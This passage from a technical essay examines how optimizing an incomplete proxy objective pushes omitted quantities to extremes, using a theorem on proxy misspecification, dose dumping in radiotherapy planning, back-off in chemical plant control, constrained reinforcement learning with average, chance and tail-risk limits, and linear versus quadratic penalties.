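*Theorem 2* is about how bad the final state can be. A problem is *u-costly* for a given proxy if pushing the proxy as high as it can go always brings the true utility down to u or lower. (If the utility never settles, it only has to keep returning to that range.) Suppose that, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u is compact for every u. Then for every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute the proxy leaves out, there is a threshold such that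 the problem is u-costly if the attribute's lower bound is below it. Conversely, if these thresholds always exist, the sets are all compact.

Compactness here means, roughly, that going too far in any direction makes the world either infeasible or bad. It fails if attributes can replace each other without limit. Suppose output and upkeep could both go below zero and the true objective were a + b. The robot could then move any number of hours from one to the other without changing the total, so the states worth at least 9 would stretch endlessly along the line a + b = 10. Maximizing output would push upkeep ever lower but do no harm.

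If the set is compact, the proxy reaches a maximum on it at some state s*, and the omitted attribute has a minimum on it. If the attribute's lower bound is below that minimum, the exchange from Theorem 1 is possible at s*. Giving up a little of the omitted attribute to raise a mentioned one lifts the proxy above its maximum on the set, so the new state lies outside the set, where utility is below u. Any path that pushes the proxy to its overall maximum must also end outside the set.

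To prove the converse, the paper takes a set that is not compact and constructs a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as far as possible while utility keeps returning to u or more. Without compactness, not every proxy is certain to cause harm, though many still can.

The lower bounds correspond to the premise about harm at the limit. In the workshop, let u be the starting value of 3.65. The threshold is then the 0.28 hours found earlier. If upkeep has a lower bound of 0.2 hours, maximizing output leaves the true objective below its starting value, and if the bound is 0.3 hours, it leaves it above. For u = 3 there is no threshold, because even zero upkeep leaves the true objective at 3.16. The workshop falls outside the theorem in this respect, since its square roots are undefined below zero. Losses can be arbitrarily large only if an attribute can fall without limit and utility falls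 with it.

The paper also gives a condition that guarantees compactness, based on what it calls *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. In the workshop, output starts with the higher sensitivity, and the two are equal at (5, 5), after which each hour taken from upkeep loses more than it gains. It is enough that every attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero, that U and C are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and that an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of the resource. Diminishing returns of this kind are common. The stronger assumptions are that everything people care about draws on one resource and that at least one omitted thing can become arbitrarily bad. (The same model yields more hopeful results when the person can keep revising the proxy while the robot works,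 provided that the robot moves slowly enough and wastes no resources, or when the robot has to keep the unmentioned attributes constant.)

### Checking the four-attribute example

To illustrate the theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls as the system optimizes the proxy. The same happens when any other pair of attributes is the proxy.

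The paper attributes this to Theorem 2, but the example does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only when that attribute is above zero. Below zero, the sum decreases as the attribute rises, and a diversity of −3 uses as much attention as a diversity of 3. The robot therefore has no reason to push diversity below zero, whatever lower bound is set on it.

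If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, its optimum sets both to 7.07 and the other two attributes to zero, for a true utility of 14.1. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a utility of 20, so the robot loses about 30 per cent of the achievable utility. Lower bounds of −1,000 would not make the result any worse. True utility rises as the proxy includes more attributes, from 10 with one to 17.3 with three.

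Whether users end up worse off than before depends on where the system starts. If revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, utility falls from 16 to 14.1. If the first two start at 1 each and the last two at 5 each, utility rises from 12 to 14.1. In the paper's scenario, diversity and well-being start high, which makes a fall more likely.

The example is easily repaired by letting each attribute s use eˢ units of attention, with 100 units available. Attention use then increases with s everywhere, and the states with utility above any given level form a compact set. The maximum utility is now 12.9. Maximizing revenue plus engagement gives −12.2 if diversity and well-being have lower bounds of −10, and −192 if the bounds are −100. Adding diversity to the proxy no longer solves the problem, because well-being alone can still lower utility to −89. The loss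 in the original example is moderate and shrinks as the list of attributes grows, but in the repaired version one omission is enough for a loss of any size. This difference comes entirely from how the attributes behave below zero, which a designer could easily treat as a technical detail.

### Dose dumping in radiotherapy

Hospitals solve problems of this kind when they plan cancer treatment. In *intensity-modulated radiation therapy* (IMRT), a machine aims beams at a tumour from several directions, and each beam is a grid of beamlets whose intensities can be adjusted separately. Voutilainen (2016) explains in *Spatial Objectives in Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* that there are too many intensities to choose by hand. Instead, the planner specifies the doses that the treatment should achieve, and an optimizer looks for intensities that come close.

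If xₖ is the intensity of beamlet k, the dose in a small cube of tissue i is

dᵢ = Σₖ Dᵢₖxₖ,

where Dᵢₖ is the dose that beamlet k delivers there per unit of intensity. Before the optimization, someone outlines the tumour and the important organs on a scan, which is known as *contouring*, and the planner sets dose limits for them. In the simplest case, a cube of a contoured organ that exceeds its limit adds half the square of the excess to a total cost, which the optimizer minimizes. A cube that lies outside every contour adds nothing at any dose, unless the planner has set some general limit.

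Limiting the dose to one organ also shifts dose to other healthy tissue. Every beam has to cross healthy tissue to reach the tumour, and the tumour needs its full dose. When a limit weakens the beamlets that cross one organ, others have to become stronger, and the routes that add least to the objective's penalty run through tissue that has no limit.

Radiotherapy planners call the result *dose dumping*. In *The Potential for Dose Dumping in Normal Tissues with IMRT*, Reddy, Mazur and colleagues (2006) reviewed 249 plans for 53 patients with prostate, cervical, or head and neck cancer. They defined dumping as a dose to normal tissue of more than 85 per cent of the dose prescribed for the tumour. In some plans, part of the rectum lay in the path of the beams but outside the contour. That part received a higher dose than the contoured part, which had dose limits. The two parts lie in different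 places, so the contour may not account for the whole difference, but one would expect this result if the optimizer penalized dose only to the contoured part.

In the full article, Reddy, Mazur and colleagues (2008) extended the review to 265 plans for 55 patients and found the same pattern in the rectum. Dumping occurred in 17 pelvic cases, at the depth where a beam deposits the most energy, with doses of 85 to 129 per cent of the prescription. One contributing factor was a tumour lying between organs that had their own dose limits. Running the optimizer for fewer iterations reduced the dumping, which fits the premise that the optimizer has to be strong enough to reach a corner solution.

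The highest doses in the review had a different cause. In some head and neck plans, the target extended a few millimetres beyond the skin into the air, and tissue in the beams' path received up to 220 per cent of the prescription. Air absorbs very little radiation, so the optimizer was probably raising the beam intensity to reach the required dose there. This case is closer to Dantzig's vinegar than to his bouillon, because the objective contained a mistake about the target. Keeping the target inside the body reduced the excess dose.

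Rosenthal, Chambers and colleagues (2008) reviewed 160 patients with cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, in *Beam Path Toxicities to Non-Target Structures During Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy*. The older technique shaped each beam to the tumour but did not vary the intensity within the beam. IMRT reduced the dose to specified organs but sent beams through tissue that the older technique had missed. Forty per cent of the IMRT patients lost hair at the back of the scalp and 30 per cent had headaches. Of those who received IMRT without chemotherapy, 76 per cent had nausea. We cannot tell from a review of past cases whether the beams caused every headache, but hair loss where beams enter or leave the head is difficult to explain in any other way.

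### Which organs the planner leaves out

Radiotherapy planners routinely omit organs. *Radiation Therapy in the German Hodgkin Study Group* describes two German trials for Hodgkin lymphoma in which planners contoured the spinal cord in more than 90 per cent of cases but each breast in only 4 to 22 per cent. They contoured the coronary vessels in none of the 225 patients treated above the diaphragm.

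Most omitted organs nevertheless receive doses within the recommended limits. Costin, Marcu and Marcu (2026), in *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, used software to contour 29 organs that their hospital did not normally outline in head and neck patients. Of 1,500 dose values from 50 patients, 8.5 per cent exceeded the limits, and these were concentrated in a few organs. The dose to the constrictor muscle, which is used in swallowing, was too high in 56 per cent of cases, but in half the patients the muscle lay partly inside the target, where no plan could have spared it fully. Russell's "often" seems about right for some organs and too strong for most.

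How much unnecessary radiation an omitted organ receives depends largely on where it is. In *Use of a Deformable Atlas to Identify Cryptic Critical Structures*, researchers re-optimized plans for brain tumours after adding structures that the original plans had ignored. The mean dose to these structures fell by 11 per cent on the side away from the tumour but by only 3 per cent on the tumour's own side, where sparing them further would have lowered the dose to the tumour. The original plans had irradiated the structures far from the tumour more than necessary because no term in the objective discouraged it.

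The heart can be a similar case. Morris, Aldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating sensitive cardiac substructure sparing into radiation therapy planning*, took 16 plans that limited the dose to the heart as a whole and re-optimized them with limits on its chambers and vessels. In five plans, the peak dose to a major coronary artery had been above 10 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose), a level associated with calcification. Re-optimization brought four of them below 10 Gy and the fifth from 29.0 down to 11.2. Doses to the tumour, lungs, oesophagus and spinal cord did not change significantly, though small increases in those doses could easily have gone undetected with only 16 plans. Morris and colleagues also caution that the dose within the target may have become less even. Still, most of the protection appears to have required little sacrifice elsewhere in the plans.

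Limiting one quantity can also reduce another. *Automatic Radiotherapy Planning for Glioblastoma Radiotherapy* reports that when planners added dose limits for the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, the maximum dose to the nearby brainstem fell by as much as 11 Gy. The original plans already met the brainstem's own limits comfortably, so the further reduction came from protecting the hippocampus.

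### Rings around the target

Planners cannot contour everything, so they also add regions that don't correspond to any organ. Teaching slides from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) call these regions *tuning structures*, which exist only for planning and give the planner more control over where the dose goes. The most common type is a ring, a shell of tissue around the target with an upper dose limit.

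*How to remove hotspots outside the PTV*, a guide by medical physicists at the Austrian hospital group Gesundheitsverbund, describes how to construct a ring around the planning target volume (PTV), which is the tumour plus a safety margin. The planner draws a shell about 2 centimetres thick and removes the innermost 3 millimetres, so that the ring's dose limit does not conflict with the dose the target needs. Some of the group's planners watch the ring during the early stages of optimization and set a limit only if its highest dose exceeds the planned target dose by more than 2 Gy.

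The guide also explains how to fix hot spots that appear anyway. The planner converts the region receiving at least 90 per cent of the prescribed dose into a structure, removes the target and a small margin from it, sets a dose limit on what is left and continues the optimization. In the guide's prostate example, this moved the highest dose back inside the target and lowered it from 106.3 to 104.1 per cent. The guide recommends the same method for head and neck plans, where dose limits on the mouth and salivary glands sometimes produce a hot spot between them.

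A ring can greatly reduce peak doses. In *Auxiliary Structures-Assisted Radiotherapy Improvement for Advanced Left Breast Cancer*, adding a structure beside the target, with a limit of 20 Gy, reduced the maximum dose there from 38.1 to 21.4 Gy in IMRT plans. The mean dose fell less, from 9.4 to 7.6 Gy. The maximum stayed slightly above 20 Gy because planning systems generally weigh such limits against other goals instead of enforcing them strictly.

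Contouring a vulnerable region can have the opposite effect. Khattar, Kumar and Navitha (2022), in *Delineation of Oral Mucosa as a Pseudo-Organ-at-Risk*, describe uncontoured regions as "dumping sites for the dose". They replanned treatment for ten patients with a limit on the mean dose to part of the lining of the mouth and nearby bone. The maximum dose stayed near 61 Gy. The mean dose fell from 31.3 Gy, but the paper reports the new mean as 7.9 Gy in one place and 24.5 Gy in another, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

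Rings have an advantage over Dantzig's limits on bran and bouillon, which each covered one food, because a ring limits the harmful quantity itself, the dose, in every kind of tissue it contains. But dose can still move outside the ring, so planners often use several structures. *Half‐beam volumetric‐modulated arc therapy in adjuvant radiotherapy for gynecological cancers* describes plans with six, two of which extend outside the body to discourage beams from the opposite side. An automated tool for prostate plans, described in *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026), places a ring between 2 and 3 centimetres from the target and aims to keep the dose there below half the prescribed dose.

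The most general version covers all the tissue outside the target. The *normal tissue objective*, as Voutilainen describes it, sets an upper limit that depends only on the distance x from the edge of the target:

f(x) = f₀e^(−k(x − m)) + f_∞(1 − e^(−k(x − m))) for x ≥ m, and f(x) = f₀ for x < m.

The limit stays at f₀ up to a distance m from the target, then falls towards f_∞ at a rate set by k. With f₀ at 100 per cent of the prescription, f_∞ at 40 per cent, m at 5 millimetres and k at 0.1 per millimetre, the limit is 62 per cent at 15 millimetres and 43 per cent at 35. The planner doesn't need to name any organs, but the formula gives fat and optic nerve the same limit if they are equally far from the target, so planners still contour the organs they know to be sensitive.

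## Explicit constraints and the margin kept from them

An explicit constraint, such as a dose limit on a ring of tissue, is the most direct way to account for a quantity that the objective leaves out. In the workshop, the designer could require at least three hours of upkeep a day, b ≥ 3. The proxy's optimum is then (7, 3), with a true value of 4.38, which is close to the maximum of 4.47 and far above the 3.16 reached without the rule.

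The optimum is still at a corner. Upkeep has fallen from 5 hours to 3, the least the rule allows, and it will stay there every day because each extra hour would take an hour away from output. If the designer chose 3 because the machines can survive an occasional week at that level, they will now run at that level every week. Since a constraint only moves the corner, a designer should set each limit at a level that would be acceptable all the time.

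The minimum doesn't have to be exact, since any level between 0.28 and 9.72 hours leaves the workshop better off than at the start. The multiplier is one hour of output per hour of upkeep at every level. It measures only how much the constraint reduces the proxy, so someone still has to judge what upkeep is worth to choose among these levels.

### Running a plant at its limits

Engineers who design control systems for chemical plants regularly deal with corner solutions. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* (Soliman, Swartz and Baker, 2008), the economic optimum of such a plant generally lies where constraints intersect. More production usually earns more money until some pump, pressure or temperature reaches its maximum.

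The usual response is *active-constraint control*, which means measuring the variable that should be at its limit and adjusting a valve or motor to hold it there. In the lecture slides *Self-optimizing control Theory*, Skogestad (2025) compares two runners. A sprinter minimizes the time over 100 metres by running at full power, with "no thinking required". A marathon runner who did the same would collapse, so the best power is in the interior and the runner needs a way to find it. Keeping a constant heart rate works fairly well, both uphill and downhill.

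Running a plant usually involves several such decisions at once. In *Online Process Optimization with Active Constraint Set Changes using Simple Control Structures*, Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad compare the number of active constraints with the number of inputs, meaning the valves and motors that the control system can adjust. If the two numbers are equal, the plant can run at its optimum without an economic model, because holding each constrained variable at its limit determines every input. If there are fewer active constraints than inputs, setting the remaining inputs requires a model or a stand-in such as the heart rate. If there are more, the control system has to give up some of the constraints.

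So a corner can be a convenient place to operate, as long as the limits are in the right places and the plant can stay within them.

### How much room to leave

No plant holds a temperature perfectly still. The feed changes, the weather changes, and the controller corrects each disturbance only after it has begun to have an effect. Engineers therefore aim for a setpoint some distance inside the limit. For a maximum, the back-off is

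B = y_max − y_s,

where y_max is the limit and y_s the setpoint. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, gives its cost as λB, where λ is the constraint's multiplier.

Suppose a reactor has to stay below 200°C. Its temperature is normally distributed around the setpoint with a standard deviation of 2°C, and each extra degree earns $50 an hour.

| Back-off | Setpoint | Share of time above 200°C | Cost per hour |
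|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 200°C | 50% | $0 |
| 4°C | 196°C | 2.3% | $200 |
| 6.2°C | 193.8°C | 0.1% | $310 |
| 9.5°C | 190.5°C | 0.0001% | $475 |

Suppose the company accepts 0.1 per cent. If a better controller halves the standard deviation to 1°C, a back-off of 3.1°C is enough and the setpoint can rise to 196.9°C. This earns another $155 an hour, or about $1.2 million over a year of 8,000 working hours. Engineers call this "squeeze and shift", because the controller squeezes the fluctuations and the setpoint then shifts towards the limit. After the shift, the reactor is above 200°C as often as before, although by smaller amounts. The company has used most of the benefit of better control to earn more money, when it could have made the reactor safer by leaving the setpoint alone.

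Soliman and colleagues note that the size of the back-off depends on the plant's dynamics, the disturbances and the control system. All three are easy to misjudge. In *Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection*, Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti write that many design studies assume perfect control to keep the calculation manageable. Under that assumption, the controlled variables need no margin for fluctuations. A plant designed this way may break its limits, so the engineers have to recompute the back-off by simulation.

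The back-off needed also depends on the shape of the temperature distribution. If the reactor's temperature had the same standard deviation but heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for instance), it would exceed the limit 0.6 per cent of the time with a back-off of 6.2°C, about six times the figure in the table.

All this applies to hard constraints, which the plant should never break, even briefly. Skogestad distinguishes them from soft constraints, where only the long-run average matters. A limit on an impurity may be soft if the product mixes in a large tank before anyone uses it. A soft constraint needs no back-off, and the plant can spend half its time beyond the limit, as in the first row of the table.

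### Selectors and priority lists

The active constraint can change from hour to hour. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) describes a well whose oil and gas flow through a feed valve into a separator. A compressor then removes the gas. To maximize production, the operator asks for a fully open valve. One controller starts closing it if the pressure at the well falls to 170 bar, since a lower pressure may damage the reservoir. If the compressor reaches full speed, the separator's pressure rises above its normal 70 bar, and at 71 bar another controller starts closing the same valve. Each controller computes a valve opening, and a *selector*, a simple logic element, sends the smallest one to the valve.

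Industry has used selectors since the 1940s, according to *Decentralized control using selectors for optimal steady-state operation with changing active constraints* (Bernardino and Skogestad, 2024). Selectors greatly reduce design work. With four constraints and five inputs, there can be 16 combinations of active constraints, and a separate set of controllers for each would require 80 controllers. The paper's proposed scheme needs nine, but it assumes at least as many inputs as constraints.

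Skogestad's second example, a barn for cows, has one input and three constraints. A fan normally runs at 50 per cent of full speed. The carbon dioxide level should stay below 1,000 parts per million (ppm) and the temperature between 5 and 20°C. Bad air and heat call for a faster fan, and cold calls for a slower one. On a winter night the demands can conflict, so the designer has to decide which constraint matters most and put its selector last, closest to the fan:

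fan speed = max(CO₂ controller, min(cold controller, max(heat controller, 50%))).

Suppose that on such a night the heat controller outputs 0 per cent, the cold controller 20 and the CO₂ controller 45. The inner maximum is 50, the minimum reduces it to 20, and the outer maximum raises it to 45. The cows have clean air, but the temperature drops below 5°C.

In a more elaborate version, the barn also has a small heater, which starts when the temperature falls to 4°C. If the heater is at full power and the temperature still falls to 0°C, the fan slows down to prevent freezing, and carbon dioxide is allowed to exceed its limit of 1,000 ppm. If it reaches a second limit of 3,000 ppm, which would make the cows sick, the fan speeds up again whatever the temperature. These schemes worked well in simulation, though Skogestad warns that noisy measurements can make some of them switch rapidly back and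 forth.

For larger plants, Reyes-Luá and Skogestad (2020), in *Systematic Design of Active Constraint Switching Using Classical Advanced Control Structures*, recommend writing down a priority list before designing any selectors. A typical list looks like this:

| Priority | Type of constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical limits of the equipment | A valve cannot be more than fully open |
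| 2 | Critical limits, often for safety | Maximum temperature or pressure |
| 3 | Less critical limits | A maximum flow that prevents excessive wear |
| 4 | Desired production rate | A target flow of product |
| 5 | Setpoints that only improve the economics | The marathon runner's heart rate |

When the plant cannot meet every constraint, the control system drops them in order, starting with the lowest priority. The order of the middle three priorities can vary, and the desired production rate often ranks above a limit such as the concentration of a by-product. An optimization program with contradictory constraints would report that no solution exists, but a running plant will still do something, so the priority list determines in advance which constraints to drop.

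### Giving an agent a budget

The standard way to constrain a learning agent is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Every action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the expected total cost has to stay within a budget d. In terms of the occupancy measure η, the problem is to

maximize Σ η(s, a)R(s, a), subject to Σ η(s, a)c(s, a) ≤ d,

along with the constraints that tie occupancies to the environment. It is still a linear program, but its best solution may involve tossing a coin.

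A delivery robot can cross a lawn or go round it by a path. Crossing the lawn earns 10 per trip and damages 4 square metres of grass, while taking the path earns 6 and damages none. The damage budget is an average of 1 square metre per trip. Always crossing the lawn breaks the budget, and always taking the path earns 6. If the robot crosses the lawn on a random quarter of its trips, it damages exactly 1 square metre and earns 7 on average, which is the most it can earn within the budget.

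Without a budget, the vertices of the feasible set are deterministic policies. The budget cuts through that set and creates new vertices partway along its edges, where each point is a mixture of two deterministic policies. By the counting argument from the diet problem, one extra constraint allows one extra nonzero occupancy, so the agent needs to randomize between two actions in at most one of the states it visits. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes another form of the result, in which an agent with W constraints can choose at random among W + 1 deterministic policies at the start and follow the chosen one throughout.

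People don't always want a randomized policy. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that a doctor may prefer a somewhat worse treatment policy that gives the same patient the same treatment every time. In most of that paper's test problems, requiring a deterministic policy barely reduced performance. The reduction was largest when an agent had to cross a grid in a limited number of steps.

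The agent needs randomness because the constraint applies to an average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) considers a constraint that must hold at every step, whatever happens next. Mixing a forbidden action with a safe one then doesn't help, because the agent still breaks the constraint whenever it takes the forbidden one. If the robot could damage at most 1 square metre on any trip, it would always take the path.

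### Average, chance and tail-risk constraints

The coin-tossing robot damages no grass on three quarters of its trips and 4 square metres on each of the rest, so it meets its budget of 1 square metre per trip on average. Constraints on an average have this weakness in general, and the smaller the share of bad episodes, the worse each one can be.

Papers on safe learning do not always make this obvious. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its policies are safe with high probability, and explains that the probability refers to the learning process. With high probability, every policy the agent tries will meet the budget on average, but any single run of such a policy may still exceed it.

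A *chance constraint* limits how often something goes wrong. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

P(the state is safe at every step of the episode) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The phrase "at every step" makes it demanding. In their tests, a humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second in episodes of ten seconds. If each of those 500 steps had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the standard that the reactor met, 39 per cent of episodes would contain a failure. Consecutive moments resemble each other in practice, so the true figure would be lower, but a margin that is sufficient at each instant can still be far too small for a whole episode.

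When Mestres and colleagues trained on this constraint directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because an episode either passes or fails, which gives the agent little guidance. They instead limited the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. If that number is at most δ, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ. This is stricter than necessary, since an episode with 50 unsafe steps counts 50 times. The humanoid learned to squat and crawl within its height limits, but it did not when trained the same way without a constraint.

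Their method also has a back-off. The algorithm can only estimate a policy's safety from a limited number of trial runs, so to be confident of meeting the constraint exactly, the designer has to tighten it by a margin that covers the estimates' bias and sampling error. More runs reduce the sampling error and so allow a smaller margin, much as better temperature control does. The experiments used fewer runs than the theory requires, so the formal guarantee does not cover them.

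A chance constraint ignores how bad the failures are, whereas a *tail-risk constraint* limits the average cost of the worst episodes. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). At the 10 per cent level, the CVaR of 100 episodes is the average cost of the ten worst.

The table compares four policies with a budget of 25 per episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use the policy in the second row as an illustration in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

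| Costs of 100 episodes | Average | Share above 25 | Average of the worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 90 cost 0, 10 cost 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 99 cost 0, 1 costs 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 200 |
| 99 cost 0, 1 costs 250 | 2.5 | 1% | 25 |

All four policies meet the budget on average. A chance constraint that lets 5 per cent of episodes exceed 25 rules out the second policy but allows the third, in which one episode has a cost of 80 times the budget. A tail-risk constraint of 25 rules out both but allows the fourth, in which one episode has a cost of ten times the budget, because the other nine of the worst ten episodes have no cost. To rule out the fourth as well, the designer would have to apply the constraint to a smaller share of episodes, and estimating the tail risk would then take many more episodes.

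### What standard algorithms achieve

Tetteh and Fleming measured these tails in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that researchers commonly use to compare safe learning methods. In the navigation tasks, a robot heads for a target among hazards and incurs a cost at each step on which it violates a safety rule. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. They trained five standard algorithms, all of which aim to keep the average cost within the budget, and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. On the easiest of three tasks the results were:

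| Algorithm | Return (total reward) | Average cost | Average of the worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO is the clearest case of an average hiding a tail, because it met the budget on average but its worst episodes reached more than five times the budget. The other four did not meet the average constraint, so their tails are weaker evidence about the choice of constraint than about the difficulty of satisfying one by trial and error. On the two harder tasks, the worst tenth of episodes reached between 9.8 and 18.2 times the budget.

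Changing the constraint did not solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter approaches on the easiest task, including two that responded directly to the tail. As they increased the pressure, the robots' return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth stayed above about 130, which was still unsafe.

Results were much better on running tasks with a speed limit. A controller that penalizes the predicted tail cost exceeded the budget in none of 200 episodes with a simulated cheetah and in 0.5 per cent of episodes with a two-legged walker, and both still ran well. In one of the navigation tasks, by contrast, at most 7 per cent of the same controller's episodes stayed within budget and earned a high return. Some standard algorithms also produced safe runners when the researchers trained them with a budget below the real one, which is another example of back-off.

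A likely explanation is that a runner can slow down slightly and keep most of its reward, while a robot among dense hazards has to pass close to them to reach its target. But at least one method kept the tail within budget in every running task and none did in any navigation task, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Most of the results are also based on three training runs, with ten episodes from each to estimate the tail.

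### Every constraint has to name its quantity

Someone has to decide which harms to limit before the designer can choose how to handle averages and tails. A limit on damaged grass does not protect the birds nesting in the hedge. Similarly, Dantzig's upper bounds on bouillon and bran restricted only those two foods.

A constraint on one quantity sometimes limits another as well. Carbon dioxide and ammonia both build up in a barn when the fan slows down, so a limit on carbon dioxide also keeps ammonia down. This works only while both gases depend on the fan. If the farmer installed a device that removed carbon dioxide from the air, and running it cost less than heating fresh air in winter, an optimizer would slow the fan and use the device to meet the limit. Ammonia would then rise without violating any constraint.

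Engineers can reply that they build up the list through hazard analysis and have never expected to complete it in one sitting. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen with more flow, less flow, no flow or reverse flow. Engineers then add what the team overlooked as accidents and near misses reveal it. They also use judgement. In the procedure that Reyes-Luá and Skogestad recommend, engineers start by listing variables and constraints from partial analysis and experience.

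This is a good reply for a plant. Its valves and motors can affect only a limited number of things, the physics stays the same for decades, and most of the incidents that add to the list are small. The reply is less convincing for an agent that can take many kinds of action, because the agent may meet its constraints in a way that no earlier system has tried, as with the device in the barn, and past incidents would give no warning of the damage.

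## Penalties and the choice of their weight

The workshop's designer could also set no limit on upkeep and instead subtract a weighted penalty for lost upkeep from the objective. The optimizer will still cut upkeep if the extra output adds more to the objective than the penalty subtracts. The designer has to choose the weight, and its effect depends heavily on the form of the penalty.

A penalty can apply to every hour of upkeep lost from the present five, or only to the hours by which upkeep falls below a limit of, say, three. Either kind can be linear, with the same penalty for each hour, or quadratic, with a larger penalty for each additional hour.

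### Four penalties for the workshop

With a linear penalty on lost upkeep, the optimizer maximizes

a − λ·max(0, 5 − b).

Once all ten hours are in use, moving an hour from upkeep to output changes the objective by 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the optimizer moves every hour and b = 0. If λ is above 1, it moves none and b = 5. At exactly 1, all values from 0 to 5 tie, so no weight makes b = 3 the only optimum. A designer who wanted three hours of upkeep and raised the weight step by step would get none at 0.99 and five hours at 1.01.

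By contrast, a quadratic penalty, (μ/2)(5 − b)², rises at a rate of μ(5 − b) per hour cut when b hours of upkeep remain. The optimizer stops cutting when this rate reaches 1, the output gained per hour cut, so b = 5 − 1/μ once μ exceeds 0.2. A weight of 0.5 leaves three hours of upkeep.

The table shows the hours of upkeep that remain under these two penalties and under the corresponding penalties for falling below three hours.

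| Weight | Linear, on hours lost from 5 | Quadratic, on hours lost from 5 | Linear, on hours short of 3 | Quadratic, on hours short of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.89 | 0 | 1.89 |
| 1.1 | 5 | 4.09 | 3 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.90 | 3 | 2.90 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.99 | 3 | 2.99 |

A linear penalty can hold upkeep only at the level where the penalty begins. The designer chooses that level directly, and the weight only has to be large enough. With a quadratic penalty, the weight determines the level, and upkeep always ends a little below the point where the penalty begins. The quadratic penalty on lost hours suits a designer who is unsure of the right level, because any weight above about 0.21 leaves the workshop better off than at the start.

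Radiotherapy planners run into the same shortfall. A quadratic penalty on excess dose would explain why the tissue beside the breast target ended up slightly above its limit.

### Why a linear penalty can be exact

Mathematicians call a penalty *exact* if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem. The linear penalty on falling short of three hours is exact, because every weight above 1 gives b = 3. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967.

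The threshold is the constraint's multiplier, the rate at which the optimum improves as the constraint is loosened. Violating the constraint by a small amount ε improves the objective by about the multiplier times ε. A linear penalty equals the weight times ε, so it exceeds this gain whenever the weight is above the multiplier. A quadratic penalty equals (μ/2)ε², which is smaller than the gain for small enough ε, however large μ is. The optimizer therefore still violates the constraint, by the multiplier divided by μ. To bring the workshop within one minute of its three hours, μ would have to be 60.

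The multiplier is usually unknown in advance and changes with circumstances. If output became twice as valuable, the multiplier on upkeep would rise from 1 to 2, and a linear penalty with a weight of 1.5, which had held upkeep at three hours, would let it fall to zero, while an explicit constraint would still hold it at three. A very large weight guards against this, and in theory it does no harm because all weights above the threshold give the same answer. In practice, the penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from zero to the full weight, and gradient methods tend to jump back and forth across it. The quadratic penalty has no kink, but a large μ makes it so steep that a gradient method has to take very small steps.

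### Soft constraints in predictive control

Exact penalties are useful even to engineers who would prefer a constraint. In *model predictive control*, a controller predicts how the plant will behave over the next several steps, finds the best sequence of inputs that keeps the plant within its limits, applies the first input, and starts again from a new measurement.

Suppose the reactor with the 200°C limit can cool by at most 2°C a minute, and a surge in the feed pushes it to 203°C. No sequence of inputs brings it below 200°C within a minute, so the optimization problem is infeasible and the solver returns no plan just when one is most needed. *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) mentions one remedy, which is to drop the constraint for part of the prediction until a solution exists. But then nothing in the optimization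 problem limits the size of the violation.

The usual remedy is to soften the limit. The controller requires the temperature to stay below 200 + ε, where ε is a *slack variable* that cannot be negative, and includes a penalty on ε in its objective. Some plan then always satisfies the softened limit. (Here a "soft" limit is one that the controller may break with a penalty, whereas Skogestad used the word for limits on a long-run average.) Most implementations of predictive control soften limits on the plant's state in this way, according to *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022). Limits on the inputs stay hard because they are physical.

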